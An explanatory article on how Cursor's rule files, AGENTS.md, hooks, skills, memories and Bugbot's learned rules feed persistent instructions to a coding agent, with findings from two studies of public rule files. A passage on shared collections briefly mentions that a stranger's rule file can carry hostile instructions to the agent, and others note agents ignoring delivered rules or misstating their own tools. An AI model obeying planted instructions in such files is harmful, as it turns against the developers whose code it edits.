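# Cursor rules and memories: persistent instructions for steering coding agents

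## From one .cursorrules file to layered project rules, 2024 to 2026

Cursor, developed by Anysphere, is a code editor with a built-in coding agent, which uses a language model to read and edit a project's files and run commands. SpaceX signed an all-stock deal in June 2026 to buy Anysphere at a value of $60 billion (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*), and the merger took effect on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. According to Cornelißen (2026, *Cursor wird Grok Build*), the editor and its agent sessions should keep working as before. Grok Build also keeps Cursor's agent harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), which is the software that assembles the model's input, gives the model tools and runs its actions.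 The rule files described here date from before the renaming and carry the old name.

A language model keeps nothing between requests. It answers using its trained parameters and its context, which is all the text sent with the request, including instructions, files and the conversation so far. The model seems to remember earlier turns in a chat because the harness resends them with each request. A new chat starts without those turns, so a developer who explained on Monday that nobody should change the generated files in `dist/` has to explain it again in a new chat on Tuesday, unless something adds the instruction to the context.

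In Cursor, a rule is a written instruction that the harness adds so the user doesn't have to retype it. According to the reference page *Rules* in Cursor's documentation, the text of an applied rule goes at the start of the model's context. A rule is therefore extra input that takes up room files and conversation could otherwise use, and it doesn't change the model itself. Most of what Anysphere built between 2024 and 2026 controls which instructions reach the model and when. The tests of 2026 addressed the separate question of whether the model then acts on them.

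### One file in the root folder

Cursor introduced its first format for a project's own instructions, a file named `.cursorrules`, in version 0.32. The *Changelog* entry is undated, but it also announces that a GPT-4 model dated 9 April 2024 had become available "a couple of days ago", which places the release in mid-April 2024. The files on GitHub fit that date. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) found one file from May 2023 and then none until 15 April 2024. The number of new files began to rise rapidly in the middle of that year.

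A .cursorrules file was a text file in the project's root folder where the developer wrote whatever the model should know. Anysphere suggested including a product description, style guidelines and notes on commonly used methods, but prescribed no structure. Sun and colleagues print an example that begins by telling the model it is an expert in TypeScript, React and a few other tools, then lists conventions for code style and file naming.

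This simplicity was a drawback in larger projects. A single file without settings can't be loaded in part, so the agent receives the database conventions even when the request is to change the colour of a button. In the forum thread *Subdirectory-Specific .cursorrules Support*, users asked for rules that would load when the agent entered a particular folder. One user described imitating this with a series of Markdown files and code comments. Cursor replied by pointing to a feature in version 0.45.

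### Project rules and the two releases of early 2025

Version 0.45, from January 2025, introduced the `.cursor/rules` folder, which let developers split their instructions across several files. According to Cursor's release notes, the agent would choose which files to use. The notes gave little other detail, and users complained on the forum that they could find no proper documentation. A forum post, *Using the "project-rules" in 0.45.2*, explained that the new project rules worked alongside `.cursorrules` but would eventually replace it. A rule could apply to a file type, a directory or a subject that its author described in words.

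That last option worked only in agent mode because a model has to read the rule's description and judge whether a request has to do with, for example, "conventions for backend services". Ordinary software can check whether a path matches a glob, which is a pattern such as `src/**/*.tsx`. The current system still uses both methods, and they fail in different ways.

Version 0.46 let project rules apply globally, as `.cursorrules` had done, and added a visual indicator of when rules would apply, according to Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh*. Sun and colleagues write that `.cursorrules` became a legacy format in February 2025, when Anysphere announced that it would eventually end support and recommended moving to the new formats.

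Cursor version 0.49, released in April 2025, added a command, `/Generate Cursor Rules`, that turned the content of a conversation into a rule file, so developers could keep the corrections they had given the agent. Cursor also began attaching rules with path patterns automatically whenever the agent read or wrote a matching file. The release notes, *Rules generation, improved agent terminal and MCP images*, also describe a fix for a "long-standing issue" in which rules that should always apply dropped out of longer conversations. Before this fix, an agent that broke an "always" rule late in a long chat may not have had the rule in its context. Complaints from that period about agents disobeying rules are therefore hard to interpret, because users couldn't tell whether the agent had ignored a rule or never received it.

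In September 2025, Cursor's documentation described `.cursorrules` as still supported but due for deprecation. A later help page, titled *Rules* like the reference page, still puts the deprecation in the future. It advises developers to copy the old text into a new project rule, set that rule to apply always, as the old file did, and delete the original.

### AGENTS.md, Team Rules, skills and hooks

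Project rules solved the problem of scope, but in a format specific to Cursor. AGENTS.md is a plain Markdown file with no settings, and many other coding agents also read it. As of version 1.5, Cursor read only one such file, in the root folder, and planned to support subfolders in version 1.6. By August 2026, Cursor supported them, so a file in `frontend/` applies when the agent works in that folder or below it, together with the AGENTS.md files in the folders above.

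Cursor also reads CLAUDE.md, the equivalent file for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and applies it to every conversation regardless of any settings added to it. Before the renaming, xAI had its own terminal agent, Grok Build, which also loaded Cursor's rules. According to xAI's *AGENTS.md*, the files it loaded included AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and, "for compatibility", the `.cursor/rules` folder. *Cursor Rules in Research Computing*, from the Cooperative Computing Lab at the University of Notre Dame, describes combining the formats, with an AGENTS.md in the root replacing the old `.cursorrules` and smaller files added under `.cursor/rules/` once a project grows.

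Cursor added Team Rules after September 2025, when its documentation did not yet list them. An administrator writes them in a web dashboard, as free text with an optional glob, and they apply in all of the team's projects. The administrator can also tick a box to enforce a rule. Members cannot switch off an enforced rule, so its text is certain to enter the context, but the model may still not comply. Anysphere acknowledges this on the same page, where it warns companies that use enforced rules for compliance not to make AI guidance their only security control.

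Hooks are better suited to guarantees of that sort. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, for example when the user submits a prompt, before the agent uses a tool or after it edits a file. The script runs whether or not the model takes the relevant instruction into account. A rule against touching `dist/` depends on the model reading and following it, whereas a hook can use a few lines of code to compare the path of each edit with the forbidden folder. Hooks can only enforce instructions that a program can check, which excludes most advice about design and style.

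Skills address a different problem, the length of procedural instructions. A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file that can hold instructions, commands and scripts for a particular kind of task. The agent loads it when the task comes up or when the user calls it from a menu. In the changelog entry for skills, two releases before *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, Cursor contrasts them with "always-on, declarative rules" and recommends them for how-to knowledge. This slightly overstates the difference, since the agent also applies a project rule with a description only when it finds the rule relevant. In practice, a rule states what should hold ("validate input at the service boundary"), while a skill explains how to do something and may include scripts for it. Plugins, the subject of the later release, bundle rules, skills and hooks into one installation.

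### How a rule reaches the model

A project rule is a text file with the ending `.mdc` in the `.cursor/rules` folder. Above the instructions stands a short block of settings, the frontmatter, with up to three fields. `alwaysApply` is true or false, `globs` holds one or more file patterns, and `description` says in a phrase what the rule is about. A complete rule can be as short as this:

```
---
globs: src/components/**/*.tsx
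alwaysApply: false
---
- Use named exports.
- Keep each component's styles in a CSS module beside it.
```

The harness checks the fields in a fixed order. If `alwaysApply` is true, the rule loads in every chat and the other two fields have no effect. If it is false and there is a glob, the rule loads once a matching file is in the context. If there is a description but no glob, the agent sees the description and fetches the full text if it considers the rule relevant. With neither, the rule loads only when the user mentions it by name with an @ sign. Guides from 2025 use other names for these settings, so the table gives both sets of names.

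| Fields set | When the text loads | Name in 2026 | Name in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `alwaysApply: true` | In every chat | Always Apply | Always |
| `globs` | When a matching file is in the context | Apply to Specific Files | Auto Attached |
| `description` only | When the agent judges it relevant | Apply Intelligently | Agent Requested |
| None | When the user types @ and the rule's name | Apply Manually | Manual |

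Project rules share the context with Team Rules and with User Rules, the personal preferences a developer sets once for all projects, such as "answer briefly". Cursor merges all the rules that apply. When rules conflict, the documented order of precedence is Team, then Project, then User.

The documentation gives an order of precedence but describes no step that detects a contradiction and deletes the losing instruction. If both instructions reach the model, it has to resolve the conflict itself and may not follow the documented order. This is an inference from how the rules are merged, not something Anysphere states. The same applies to AGENTS.md files in nested folders, where the more specific file is supposed to take precedence. That is the reverse of the order for layered rules, in which an organisation's general instruction overrides a project's specific one. The documented order doesn't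 include AGENTS.md, so there is no official answer for which takes precedence when such a file conflicts with a project rule.

Rules do not apply to every part of Cursor. They have no effect on Tab, which suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. When project rules launched in January 2025, they did not cover Inline Edit, where the developer selects a passage and asks for a change on the spot. The documentation included Inline Edit by that September, and the 2026 reference page excludes only User Rules from it. According to the help page, however, all rules are limited to the agent's chat, which rules out both Inline Edit and Bugbot, Cursor's agent for reviewing proposed code changes. It is safer for a developer who relies on a rule to assume that it applies only in the agent's chat.

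### One request, four rule files

Suppose a web project has these four files in its rules folder, each with a few lines of instructions below the settings:

```
general.mdc      alwaysApply: true
components.mdc   alwaysApply: false   globs: src/components/**/*.tsx
services.mdc     alwaysApply: false   description: How we write backend services
migrations.mdc   alwaysApply: false
```

A developer opens a new chat and asks the agent to give the button in `src/components/Button.tsx` a disabled state.

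The text of `general.mdc` is in the context from the start, as it is for any request. The text of `components.mdc` is added when `Button.tsx` enters the context, either because the developer attached the file or the agent opened it. The two asterisks in the glob match any number of folders, including none, so a file directly inside `components` also matches.

The agent gets only the description of `services.mdc`. A disabled button has nothing to do with backend services, so the agent should not fetch the rest of the file. But this is a judgement, and it would be harder if the developer had asked for a button that saves the form to the server. The agent might or might not fetch the rule then. `migrations.mdc`, which covers database changes, is not loaded at all because nobody typed `@migrations`.

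Small slips in the settings change this outcome, and they are easy to miss:

- Without its description, `services.mdc` has the same settings as `migrations.mdc`. The agent can no longer pick it out, even for a request that is entirely about services, and the rule waits for a mention by name. A missing description is one of the first things that Cursor's help page tells users to check when a rule seems to have no effect.
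- Under the name `components.md`, the second file drops out of the system, whatever it contains. Cursor ignores plain `.md` files in the rules folder.
- With `alwaysApply` set to true, `components.mdc` loads in every chat, including those about the database, because the setting overrides the glob.

Suppose the developer also has a User Rule specifying default exports, while `components.mdc` specifies named ones (two ways for a file to make its code available to other files). The model receives both rules. The project rule should take precedence, but if the model writes a default export anyway, the developer will not find the cause in the settings, because the harness delivered both rules as it should have.

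### Anysphere's advice on writing rules

Because each loaded rule takes up context, Anysphere recommends keeping rules under 500 lines and splitting longer ones into files that can load separately. It offers no measurements for that limit, which is best read as a rule of thumb. Five hundred lines is also generous for a rule that may be included in every request, since the company's own examples are three or four lines each.

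The other recommendations cover what to leave out. A rule should point to a file in the project instead of copying its contents, because the copy goes stale when the code changes. Style guides belong in a linter, a program that checks code against fixed conventions, since the agent already knows the common ones. The agent also knows the commands for popular tools such as npm and git, so rules don't need to list them. Anysphere also advises against instructions for edge cases that seldom arise.

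Cursor's most useful advice may be to start with few rules and add one only when the agent repeatedly makes the same mistake. The developer can then check whether the mistake stops, a test that isn't available for rules written in advance or copied from another project. Anysphere also suggests committing each rule to version control so that the whole team gets it, and revising it after further mistakes. Developers can have the agent make the revision by mentioning `@cursor` in a GitHub discussion, though Cornelißen reports that they should write `@Build` from 7 December 2026.

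## What developers wrote in rule files and what they copied, 2024 to 2025

Sun and colleagues at Leiden University collected 12,110 public `.cursorrules` files from 11,427 GitHub repositories and found that 67.3% never changed after the developer added them. Another 16.1% changed once. A developer who adds a rule only after the agent repeats a mistake should end up with a file that changes often, a line or two at a time, and most of these files didn't develop that way.

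Sun and colleagues built the collection by searching GitHub for the file name in April and October 2025 and keeping the latest version of each file. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, so they split the search with extra keywords, but may still have missed some files. They set no minimum for a project's size or popularity. The number of new files per month grew rapidly in mid-2024, levelled off from about September, and fell in the summer of 2025. They attribute the fall to the newer formats.

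The files are short, with a median of 3.26 KB, or about a page of text. Half are between 1.73 and 5.97 KB, although the largest is 304 KB. The projects are small too, as 68.5% of the repositories have a single maintainer and the median repository has 29 commits. Web languages make up just over half of the languages in use. Sun and colleagues conclude that many of the repositories were toy projects made by people trying out Cursor or learning to program.

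Nobody has reason to update a rule file in an abandoned experiment, and a file from September 2025 had only weeks to change before the second search. The 67.3% therefore includes developers who were content with their rules as well as those who forgot about them or dropped the project.

About 41% of the rule files appeared within a day of the repository's creation, and 61% of the commits that added one touched more than ten files at once. An agent has little opportunity to repeat a mistake in a project's first day, which suggests that many developers brought their rules from somewhere else. However, some may have worked on their own computers for weeks before uploading everything to GitHub, so the dates alone don't prove this.

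### What 65 of the files contained

Sun and colleagues also read a random sample of 65 files, 51 in the old format and 14 `.mdc` files, and labelled each passage by subject. One researcher did most of the labelling. A second independently labelled five files, then another five after the team revised its definitions. Agreement between the two researchers rose from 0.674 to 0.897, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

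Code quality and engineering practice accounted for 30.4% of the labelled passages, project structure and configuration for 18.3%, and maintainability for 14.4%. The paper gives the share for instructions about the agent's behaviour as 14.1% in its text and 8.2% in its table. Only the lower figure allows the categories to add up to 100%. Sun and colleagues caution that 65 files can't represent the whole collection.

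The most common label was for passages about languages and frameworks, often combined with a role for the model to adopt. Prohibitions were also common, though some were too vague to check, such as "DO NOT write complicated and confusing code". The `.mdc` files had more code examples than the older files (6.8% of passages compared with 1.9%), and several showed a correct version beside a wrong one.

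Security made up 4.2% of the passages, including about 2.5% that gave advice and about 1.5% that contained what Sun and colleagues call "security smells". A smell is a pattern that hints at a problem without being a vulnerability. One developer had left a path to a data file in a personal Dropbox folder. Another noted that the key for signing login tokens defaults to "banana" if nobody sets one.

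Contradictory instructions also count as smells, on the grounds that they make the generated code unpredictable. One file required component names in camelCase, which starts with a small letter, and later in PascalCase, which starts with a capital. It gave `AuthWizard` as the example for both. Cursor's order of precedence doesn't resolve this conflict, because it ranks different kinds of rules and both lines are in the same file.

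### Rules in more established projects

Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied a different group of projects. They searched for `.mdc` files with Sourcegraph, a code search tool that covers public GitHub repositories with at least one star. Excluding forks and archived projects, they found 487 repositories. They then removed 86, half because the rules weren't in English and most of the rest because they had no usable rules. The remaining 401 repositories contained 1,876 rule files.

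These are mostly serious projects. They average 5,511 commits and 7,064 stars, and organisations own 73% of them.

Jiang and Nam both read the rules of 30 repositories, chosen to cover ten topics, and developed labels from them. Their agreement with each other was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every line of the rules three times, and they kept the majority label. On the original 30 repositories, the model's agreement with the two researchers was 0.64 and 0.65. Its agreement may be lower on the other 371, because the labels and the examples in its prompt came from the original 30.

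The labels fall into five themes. A repository counts towards a theme if any of its rules contains such a line.

| Theme | Share of repositories | Share of lines | A rule from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 89% | 33% | "Cache expensive operations." |
| Project information | 85% | 35% | "Setting up the environment, installing dependencies" (describes the folder `setup/`) |
| Conventions | 84% | 15% | "Favor the use of functional components over class components." |
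| Directives aimed at the model | 50% | 8% | "Avoid unnecessary verbosity and tangential remarks." |
| Examples | 50% | 9% | The word "Example" and a link to a pull request in `brainlid/langchain` |

Conventions are specific to a project or framework, while guidelines would apply to almost any software. Jiang and Nam say that experienced developers already know many of the guidelines, and a capable model probably does too. The figures for examples are a minimum because Jiang and Nam removed code blocks before their analysis.

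Most of the project information explains what the parts of the software do. Some of it records recent changes, such as a note that the project no longer needs the package `autoprefixer`. These notes appear in 17% of the repositories but make up only 1% of the lines. They are among the more useful things to write down because the change is often not obvious from the code and a model's training data may still reflect the old practice.

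Directives aimed at the model have no counterpart in ordinary documentation. Some set a role or a tone, and others leave a decision to the developer, such as the instruction not to run a project's `test-teardown` command even when the tests succeed. These directives were somewhat less common in repositories that had existed for years before someone added rules.

Jiang and Nam also found that guidelines averaged 92 lines in JavaScript projects and 50 in TypeScript projects. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which developers declare what kind of data each part of the code handles. Jiang and Nam suggest that developers can explain less because a model can infer more from these declarations. But the sample had only 17 JavaScript projects, so a few very long rule sets could account for the gap.

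### Why the two studies differ

Most of the difference comes from the choice of projects. The Leiden collection could include a personal experiment with no stars, while Jiang and Nam's could not. More than half of the projects whose dates Jiang and Nam could compare were over two years old when they added a rules folder, so their developers already had code and habits to describe.

Repositories that kept their rules in the recommended folder were also more likely to update them. Of these 374 repositories, 281 (75%) had changed the folder after creating it, compared with 33% for `.cursorrules` files. Part of that gap comes from the format, since adding a second file counts as a change to the folder, whereas the older format had only one file to edit.

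The two studies found similar proportions of security advice. Security accounts for 2% of the lines in Jiang and Nam's material, close to the 2.5% of passages in which Sun and colleagues found security advice. Jiang and Nam also report that security appears in 34% of repositories, but that figure is higher because a single line about security is enough for a repository to count. In both samples, developers who mentioned security usually did so briefly.

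### Shared collections

Developers who didn't want to write a rule file from scratch could copy one from a public collection. The best known on GitHub is PatrickJS's awesome-cursorrules, which dates from September 2024. It had 41,000 stars, 3,500 forks and 87 contributors on 28 October 2026, according to Star History's *PatrickJS/awesome-cursorrules*. Context Awesome's *awesome-cursorrules* lists 219 entries in the collection, most for a particular framework or tool, such as Angular with TypeScript. The collection's CC0 licence lets anyone reuse the text without giving credit.

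The website cursor.directory began as a side project. In the launch post, *Cursor Directory*, pontusab describes building it with a colleague during a "Saturday hack night" and invites readers to copy a `.cursorrules` file into their project. The makers are a developer and a designer who also run two startups, Midday and Languine, according to Cursor Directory.

By late 2026 Cursor Directory had become a directory of plugins, which it advertised as coming "from 91.4k+ developers", a number that probably includes people who never wrote one. Rule sets for single frameworks still fill much of the list. The rule set for Next.js, a framework for building websites, has the highest number beside it, 40,200, but it is unclear from the site whether this counts installations, views or something else.

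Collections also draw on one another. In the Cursor forum post *Created a collection of 879 .mdc Cursor Rules files for you all*, sanjeed5 credited awesome-cursorrules and described a script that used a language model to convert `.cursorrules` files to the newer format. The conversion made the rules easier to load selectively but could not add anything about the projects that would use them.

Anysphere has made borrowing even easier. A user can paste the address of any GitHub repository they can access into Cursor's settings, and Cursor places all its `.mdc` files in a subfolder of `.cursor/rules/imported`. The company's documentation also sends users to cursor.directory for community plugins, while Cursor's *Plugins* describes a separate official marketplace where staff manually review each plugin and each update. Review matters because a rule file from a stranger can carry hostile instructions,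 as Karliner (2025) demonstrated for the company Pillar Security in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*. Cursor told Pillar Security that this risk was the users' responsibility.

### How much developers copied

In Jiang and Nam's sample, 28.7% of all lines (19,917) were exact duplicates of lines elsewhere. Among repositories whose rules were not complete duplicates, the average share of duplicated lines was 16.3%, but it exceeded 96% in the top ten. Directives aimed at the model were duplicated at a higher rate than the other themes, perhaps because they transfer easily between projects.

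Exact matching is a rough measure of copying. It can count a short sentence about using TypeScript as copied when two developers wrote it independently, and it misses rules that someone copied and then reworded or passed through a language model. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

Jiang and Nam traced some of the lines by hand. The project papermark took the instruction "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from the repository of Trigger.dev, a tool it depends on. The project shadcn-table shares the line "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication" with other repositories built on similar technology. The same advice against duplication also appears in *Standard.js*, a rule shared on Cursor Directory.

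### What a borrowed rule can add

Of the two traced lines, the Trigger.dev one is a good deal more useful. It settles a choice that a model could easily get wrong, because older versions of a package may be common in its training data, and the people who wrote it know their own product. The line about duplication states a general preference that already appears many times in a model's training data, and it doesn't identify where this project keeps the code to be reused.

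Most of the Standard.js rule is similarly general. It requires two-space indentation, single quotes and no unused variables, all of which a linter can check more reliably. Such lines can still help when the developer wants one of several acceptable styles. But the rule opens with a list of nine technologies, including Zustand, a library for managing an application's data. An agent with this rule in its context might add Zustand to a project that doesn't use it.

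Rules from a framework's own developers can supply facts that are newer than the model's training data. The Angular web framework's team publishes a file with instructions tied to particular releases. One instruction is not to set the `OnPush` option explicitly, because it has been the default since version 22. This avoids a redundant line of code in version 22, but in version 21, where `OnPush` isn't the default, an agent following it would leave out a setting the developer may need. Anyone who copies such a file has to check that it matches the version in use, and check again after each upgrade.

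A borrowed rule's settings may not suit the new project either. A glob for `src/components/` matches nothing if the borrower keeps components in `app/ui/`.

A shared rule file cannot include details specific to the project of a developer who copies it, such as which folder holds generated code or why the team rejected an obvious design. An agent can discover some of this by reading the code, but the reasons behind past decisions are harder to recover, so the developer still has to write them down.

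### Private projects and effects

Both studies cover only public code, and companies may write quite different rules for private projects. Even a search of a company's own repositories would miss its Team Rules and User Rules, which are not files in the project. The studies also don't establish how common rule files are. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier survey of more mature open-source projects, only 5% of which had any such file.

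Neither study measured whether the rules worked. A developer may leave a file unchanged because it works or because it has no effect, and many projects may share a line because it was easy to copy. Jiang and Nam call the effect on a model's performance an open question and propose comparing an agent's results with and without each type of content. They single out project information, which takes up the largest share of the lines, because it's unclear whether writing it down helps more than letting the agent search the project's files.

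## Memories and learned rules, 2025 to 2026

Developers often explain project details in conversation before anyone writes them down, usually after the agent gets something wrong. In May 2025, Anysphere began testing memories in Cursor 0.51. The feature saved facts from a user's conversations and supplied them in later ones. According to a user in the forum thread *0.51*, the setting's description included the phrase "Automatically create user rules based on your chats".

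Memories became a public beta in Cursor 1.0 on 4 June 2025. Users had to switch the feature on, and Cursor kept a separate set of memories for each person in each project, according to Cursor's *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*. General release followed in July with version 1.2, and version 2.1 removed memories from the settings in November.

### How a memory reached the model

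Cursor described a "sidecar", a second model that followed the conversation in the background and extracted facts worth keeping as memories. The agent could also call a tool to save a memory when the user asked it to remember something or when it found information that seemed important for later sessions.

The sidecar had to predict which remarks would still apply later. "Skip the tests for now" may be meant for one afternoon, but if saved as a memory, it could mislead the agent for much longer. In version 1.2, Anysphere added user approval for memories generated in the background "to preserve trust", according to Cursor's *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab*. Cursor said on its forum that users could also edit a memory before the agent used it.

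Anysphere stored the text and a search index for it on its own servers. A user might collect hundreds of memories, too many to send with every request, so Cursor searched the index for the most relevant ones and added those to the context. Suppose a developer mentions that a project uses the package manager pnpm. The sidecar proposes this as a memory, and the developer approves it. When the developer asks for a new dependency in a later chat, the search should find the note about pnpm.

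Staff didn't explain how the search determined relevance or how many memories it could add to a request. That made memories harder to predict than rules with a glob.

### Why memories clashed with privacy mode

At first, memories didn't work in privacy mode, in which Anysphere doesn't store a user's raw code. One user in the *0.51* thread had assumed that memories would be stored on the user's own computer, and suspected a "dark pattern", a design that pushes people into a choice they wouldn't otherwise make, in this case giving up privacy mode.

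A staff member denied this and said that memories had to be on the company's infrastructure so that Cursor could search them. Other users objected that Cursor also indexed their code, and that privacy mode allowed it. The staff member replied that Anysphere kept only an index of the code, but kept both an index and the contents of memories. This difference matters because a single sentence about how a company's login system works can be as sensitive as the code itself.

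The case for keeping the contents on a server was weaker. Staff wanted to avoid slowing down users' computers and to allow much larger collections. One user pointed out that nobody had hundreds of memories yet because the feature was new, so Anysphere could have started with local storage and asked for permission once a collection grew. Several others wrote that they couldn't use the feature because of non-disclosure agreements with clients or employers. The staff member thought a version compatible with privacy mode was likely but didn't promise one.

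Cursor later offered a setting called Privacy Mode with Storage. Anysphere promised not to train on users' code under this setting, but could store some of it for features that needed storage, such as its remote Background Agent. This would not help a contractor who is not allowed to store a client's code with a third party. A user asked in the same thread what data Anysphere would store, for how long, and whether it would be encrypted. Another user later reported that the choice between the two privacy modes had disappeared from the settings.

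### A memory compared with a rule file

Both memories and rules end up as text in the model's context. They differ in how the text gets there and in who can see and change it.

| | Memory | Project rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A model, from a conversation | Usually a developer, sometimes the agent on request |
| Where the text is | Anysphere's servers | A file in the project |
| Who can read it | The user, in Cursor's settings | Anyone with access to the project |
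| Whether a team shares it | No | Yes, once someone commits the file |
| Whether changes are tracked | Not in the project's version control | Yes, once the file is under version control |
| What decides when it loads | A search for relevant memories | The settings at the top of the file |

A forum reply in *Cursor v1.2* recommended memories for short facts, such as which framework to use, and project rules for detailed requirements, such as how to use that framework. This is a sensible habit, but a rule can also be one line long. Memories removed the need to create a file and allowed a personal note to apply to a single project, which a User Rule could not do.

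Some users found memories unhelpful, and others couldn't get them to last. One user wrote in *Cursor v1.2* that they had disabled memories because they caused "major context issues", and that they did better with short, focused sessions. A user in the *0.51* thread reported losing memories every time Cursor closed. Another complained in *Agents have lost access to memory capability*, from November 2025, that memories had been broken for months.

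### Withdrawal and conflicting explanations

Cursor's release notes for version 2.1, *Improved Plan Mode, AI Code Review in Editor, and Instant Grep*, list the removal of custom modes, which let users set up specialised versions of the agent, but not the removal of memories. Users found out when their memories vanished from their settings. One user complained about both losses in *Custom modes and memories gone in 2.1*, but the staff reply covered only custom modes.

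Another user had created a memory each time the agent made a mistake and considered the collection a competitive advantage. In *Are my memories gone?* (2025), staff told this user that Anysphere had intentionally removed the feature, and that the "Export memories" command would save the contents as an `.mdc` file. In *Memories not showing*, staff dated the removal to version 2.1.17, but a user of version 2.1.34 reported that the export command wasn't available. Others recovered their memories by reinstalling version 2.0.77 and copying them out.

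In January 2026, staff gave a different account, replying in *Memory tool dissapeared* (2026) that Anysphere had removed only the screen for managing memories and that users could still ask the agent to save a new memory or delete them all. The user who had started the thread answered angrily that the agent had already said it had no such tool. Another user had installed a separate memory tool months earlier, believing the feature was gone.

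A staff reply in *Can't clear memories* combined the two accounts: Anysphere had removed the feature, but "it still works, just without a UI". The thread began with a user of version 2.2.44 who wanted to reset Cursor completely and found that the agent still had access to 32 memories. Staff suggested typing "Delete all memories". Another user with the same problem had tried this, and the agent answered that `update_memory`, the tool for changing memories, wasn't available, though it could still list every memory with its ID. This user had been starting each chat by telling the agent to ignore its memories.

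The reports are consistent with each other if Cursor kept retrieving old memories in some installations after the agent lost the tool for changing them. An agent can be wrong about its own tools, so its answers alone are weak evidence, but the same problem had appeared before the withdrawal. In *Agents have lost access to memory capability*, a user of version 2.0.77 quoted an error message that `update_memory` could not be found, although older memories were still reaching the context. Staff called this a "known recurring issue". In January, they suggested removing unwanted memories by going back to version 2.0.77, deleting them in the settings, and updating again. Developers can delete a rule in one step because it is a file on their own computer.

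Anysphere gave no reason for the withdrawal in the release notes or in these replies. A month earlier, in *2.0 has lost a lot of functionality*, staff had attributed other removals to low use and to models getting better at gathering context themselves. Either reason could also apply to memories, but the staff reply wasn't about them. The user who had mentioned a competitive advantage could "see the reasoning" after moving everything into rule files, because memories were "almost no different" from `.mdc` files. That is a user's guess, but a plausible one, because if the two did nearly the same job, Anysphere was maintaining a second storage system mainly to save developers some typing.

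### Notes that the agent keeps for itself

Anysphere soon brought back automatic notes in other forms. Cursor's *continual-learning* (2026) skill is part of a plugin that reads transcripts of past conversations and writes what it finds into AGENTS.md. A registry of agent skills first recorded the skill on 19 February 2026.

The process starts with a hook that runs when the agent finishes its work. Cursor's *Continual Learning* explains that, by default, the hook acts only if at least ten turns have been completed, at least two hours have passed since the last run, and the transcript has changed. It then instructs the agent to start a subagent, a helper with its own instructions, to go through new or changed transcripts. The subagent first reads the existing AGENTS.md so that it can update matching entries instead of adding duplicates. It writes plain bullet points under two headings, "Learned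 User Preferences" and "Learned Workspace Facts".

This puts the notes where a developer can read, edit and delete them, which solves the worst problem of the withdrawn feature. But the bullet points don't include the evidence behind them, so a colleague who doubts one can't trace it to a conversation. The plugin's description also mentions no approval step like the one in version 1.2, though developers who notice the edits can still review them before committing the file. Early on, some users got no notes at all. In *Continual Learning plugin*, staff confirmed a bug that made Cursor look for the hook's script in the wrong folder.

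Unlike private memories, a shared file can put one developer's preference for short answers into the whole team's instructions. On 23 May 2026, yuranich (2026) proposed a change to the *continual-learning* plugin that would write personal preferences to a separate file, `AGENTS.local.md`, outside the project. Facts about the project would go there too unless the user named a shared file for them. Even then, the plugin would not write to a file that might be committed by accident unless the user overrode the check.

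Cursor's review agent, Bugbot, found that one of the proposal's messages to the subagent contradicted the instructions elsewhere on where to put those facts, and yuranich corrected the message. The planned tests check where the plugin writes, but not whether Cursor then loads a file with that name from that folder, which the proposal depends on. The pull request was still open on 1 July 2026. In August, Cursor still listed the plugin as providing memory updates for AGENTS.md, which suggests that the default hadn't changed.

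In March 2026, Anysphere also gave a memory tool to Automations, agents that run in the cloud on a schedule or in response to events such as a Slack message. The tool lets the agents learn from past runs, according to Cursor's *Automations*. An agent that sorts failed tests every night could note that one of them fails at random. These agents often run unattended, so there may be no user to correct a bad note when the agent writes it.

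### Bugbot's learned rules

Developers react to Bugbot's comments on their pull requests, which gives it a better source of corrections than a chat transcript. In April 2026, Anysphere's software began turning those reactions into instructions called learned rules.

Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* lists three signals that Bugbot turns into candidate rules: a downvote on a Bugbot comment, a reply explaining what was wrong with the comment, and a human reviewer's comment on a problem that Bugbot missed. Bugbot checks the candidates against new pull requests, and those that gather enough support become active and begin to influence reviews. If an active rule draws consistently negative feedback, Bugbot can disable it. Developers can also edit or delete rules in the dashboard, or add new ones with the command `@cursor remember`. Cursor recommends using this command alongside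 written review rules in `.cursor/BUGBOT.md`.

If a team keeps downvoting Bugbot's warnings about missing error handling in test files, Bugbot might propose a rule not to report these, and activate it after more similar downvotes. Once the warnings stop, developers can no longer downvote or defend them. If the rule also hides a real bug, Bugbot will get feedback about it only when a human reviewer spots the bug and comments.

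By the time of the announcement, more than 110,000 repositories had enabled learning and had produced more than 44,000 rules. That is about four rules for every ten repositories, so most repositories must have had none.

Zhao also reports that developers resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot identified when it left beta in July 2025, and 78% by April 2026. The 78% figure comes from 50,310 pull requests in public repositories, where a language model judged whether developers had addressed each comment before merging. Greptile, the next-best product in the comparison, reached 63%.

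Learned rules should not be credited with the 26-point rise. Before their release, Zhao writes, all improvements had come from offline experiments, in which Anysphere changed Bugbot, tested the change and released it if the rate went up. *Building a better Bugbot* describes one earlier change that reversed the prompting strategy, so that the model would investigate anything suspicious instead of holding back. The April release also included access to outside tools and a "Fix All" button, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*. The button makes it easier to resolve comments whether or not the comments have improved. Anysphere also uses the feedback behind learned rules in the test cases it evaluates Bugbot with, according to Arize's *Inside Cursor’s agent factory*, so the feedback can improve reviews even in repositories that never enabled learning.

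To isolate the effect of learning, Anysphere would have to turn it on in randomly chosen repositories and compare them with the rest over the same weeks. Zhao reports no such comparison. The rate is also an imperfect measure of quality. Zhao treats unresolved comments as false positives, but developers sometimes ignore real bugs or change harmless code to satisfy a reviewer.

### Checking changes against recorded lessons

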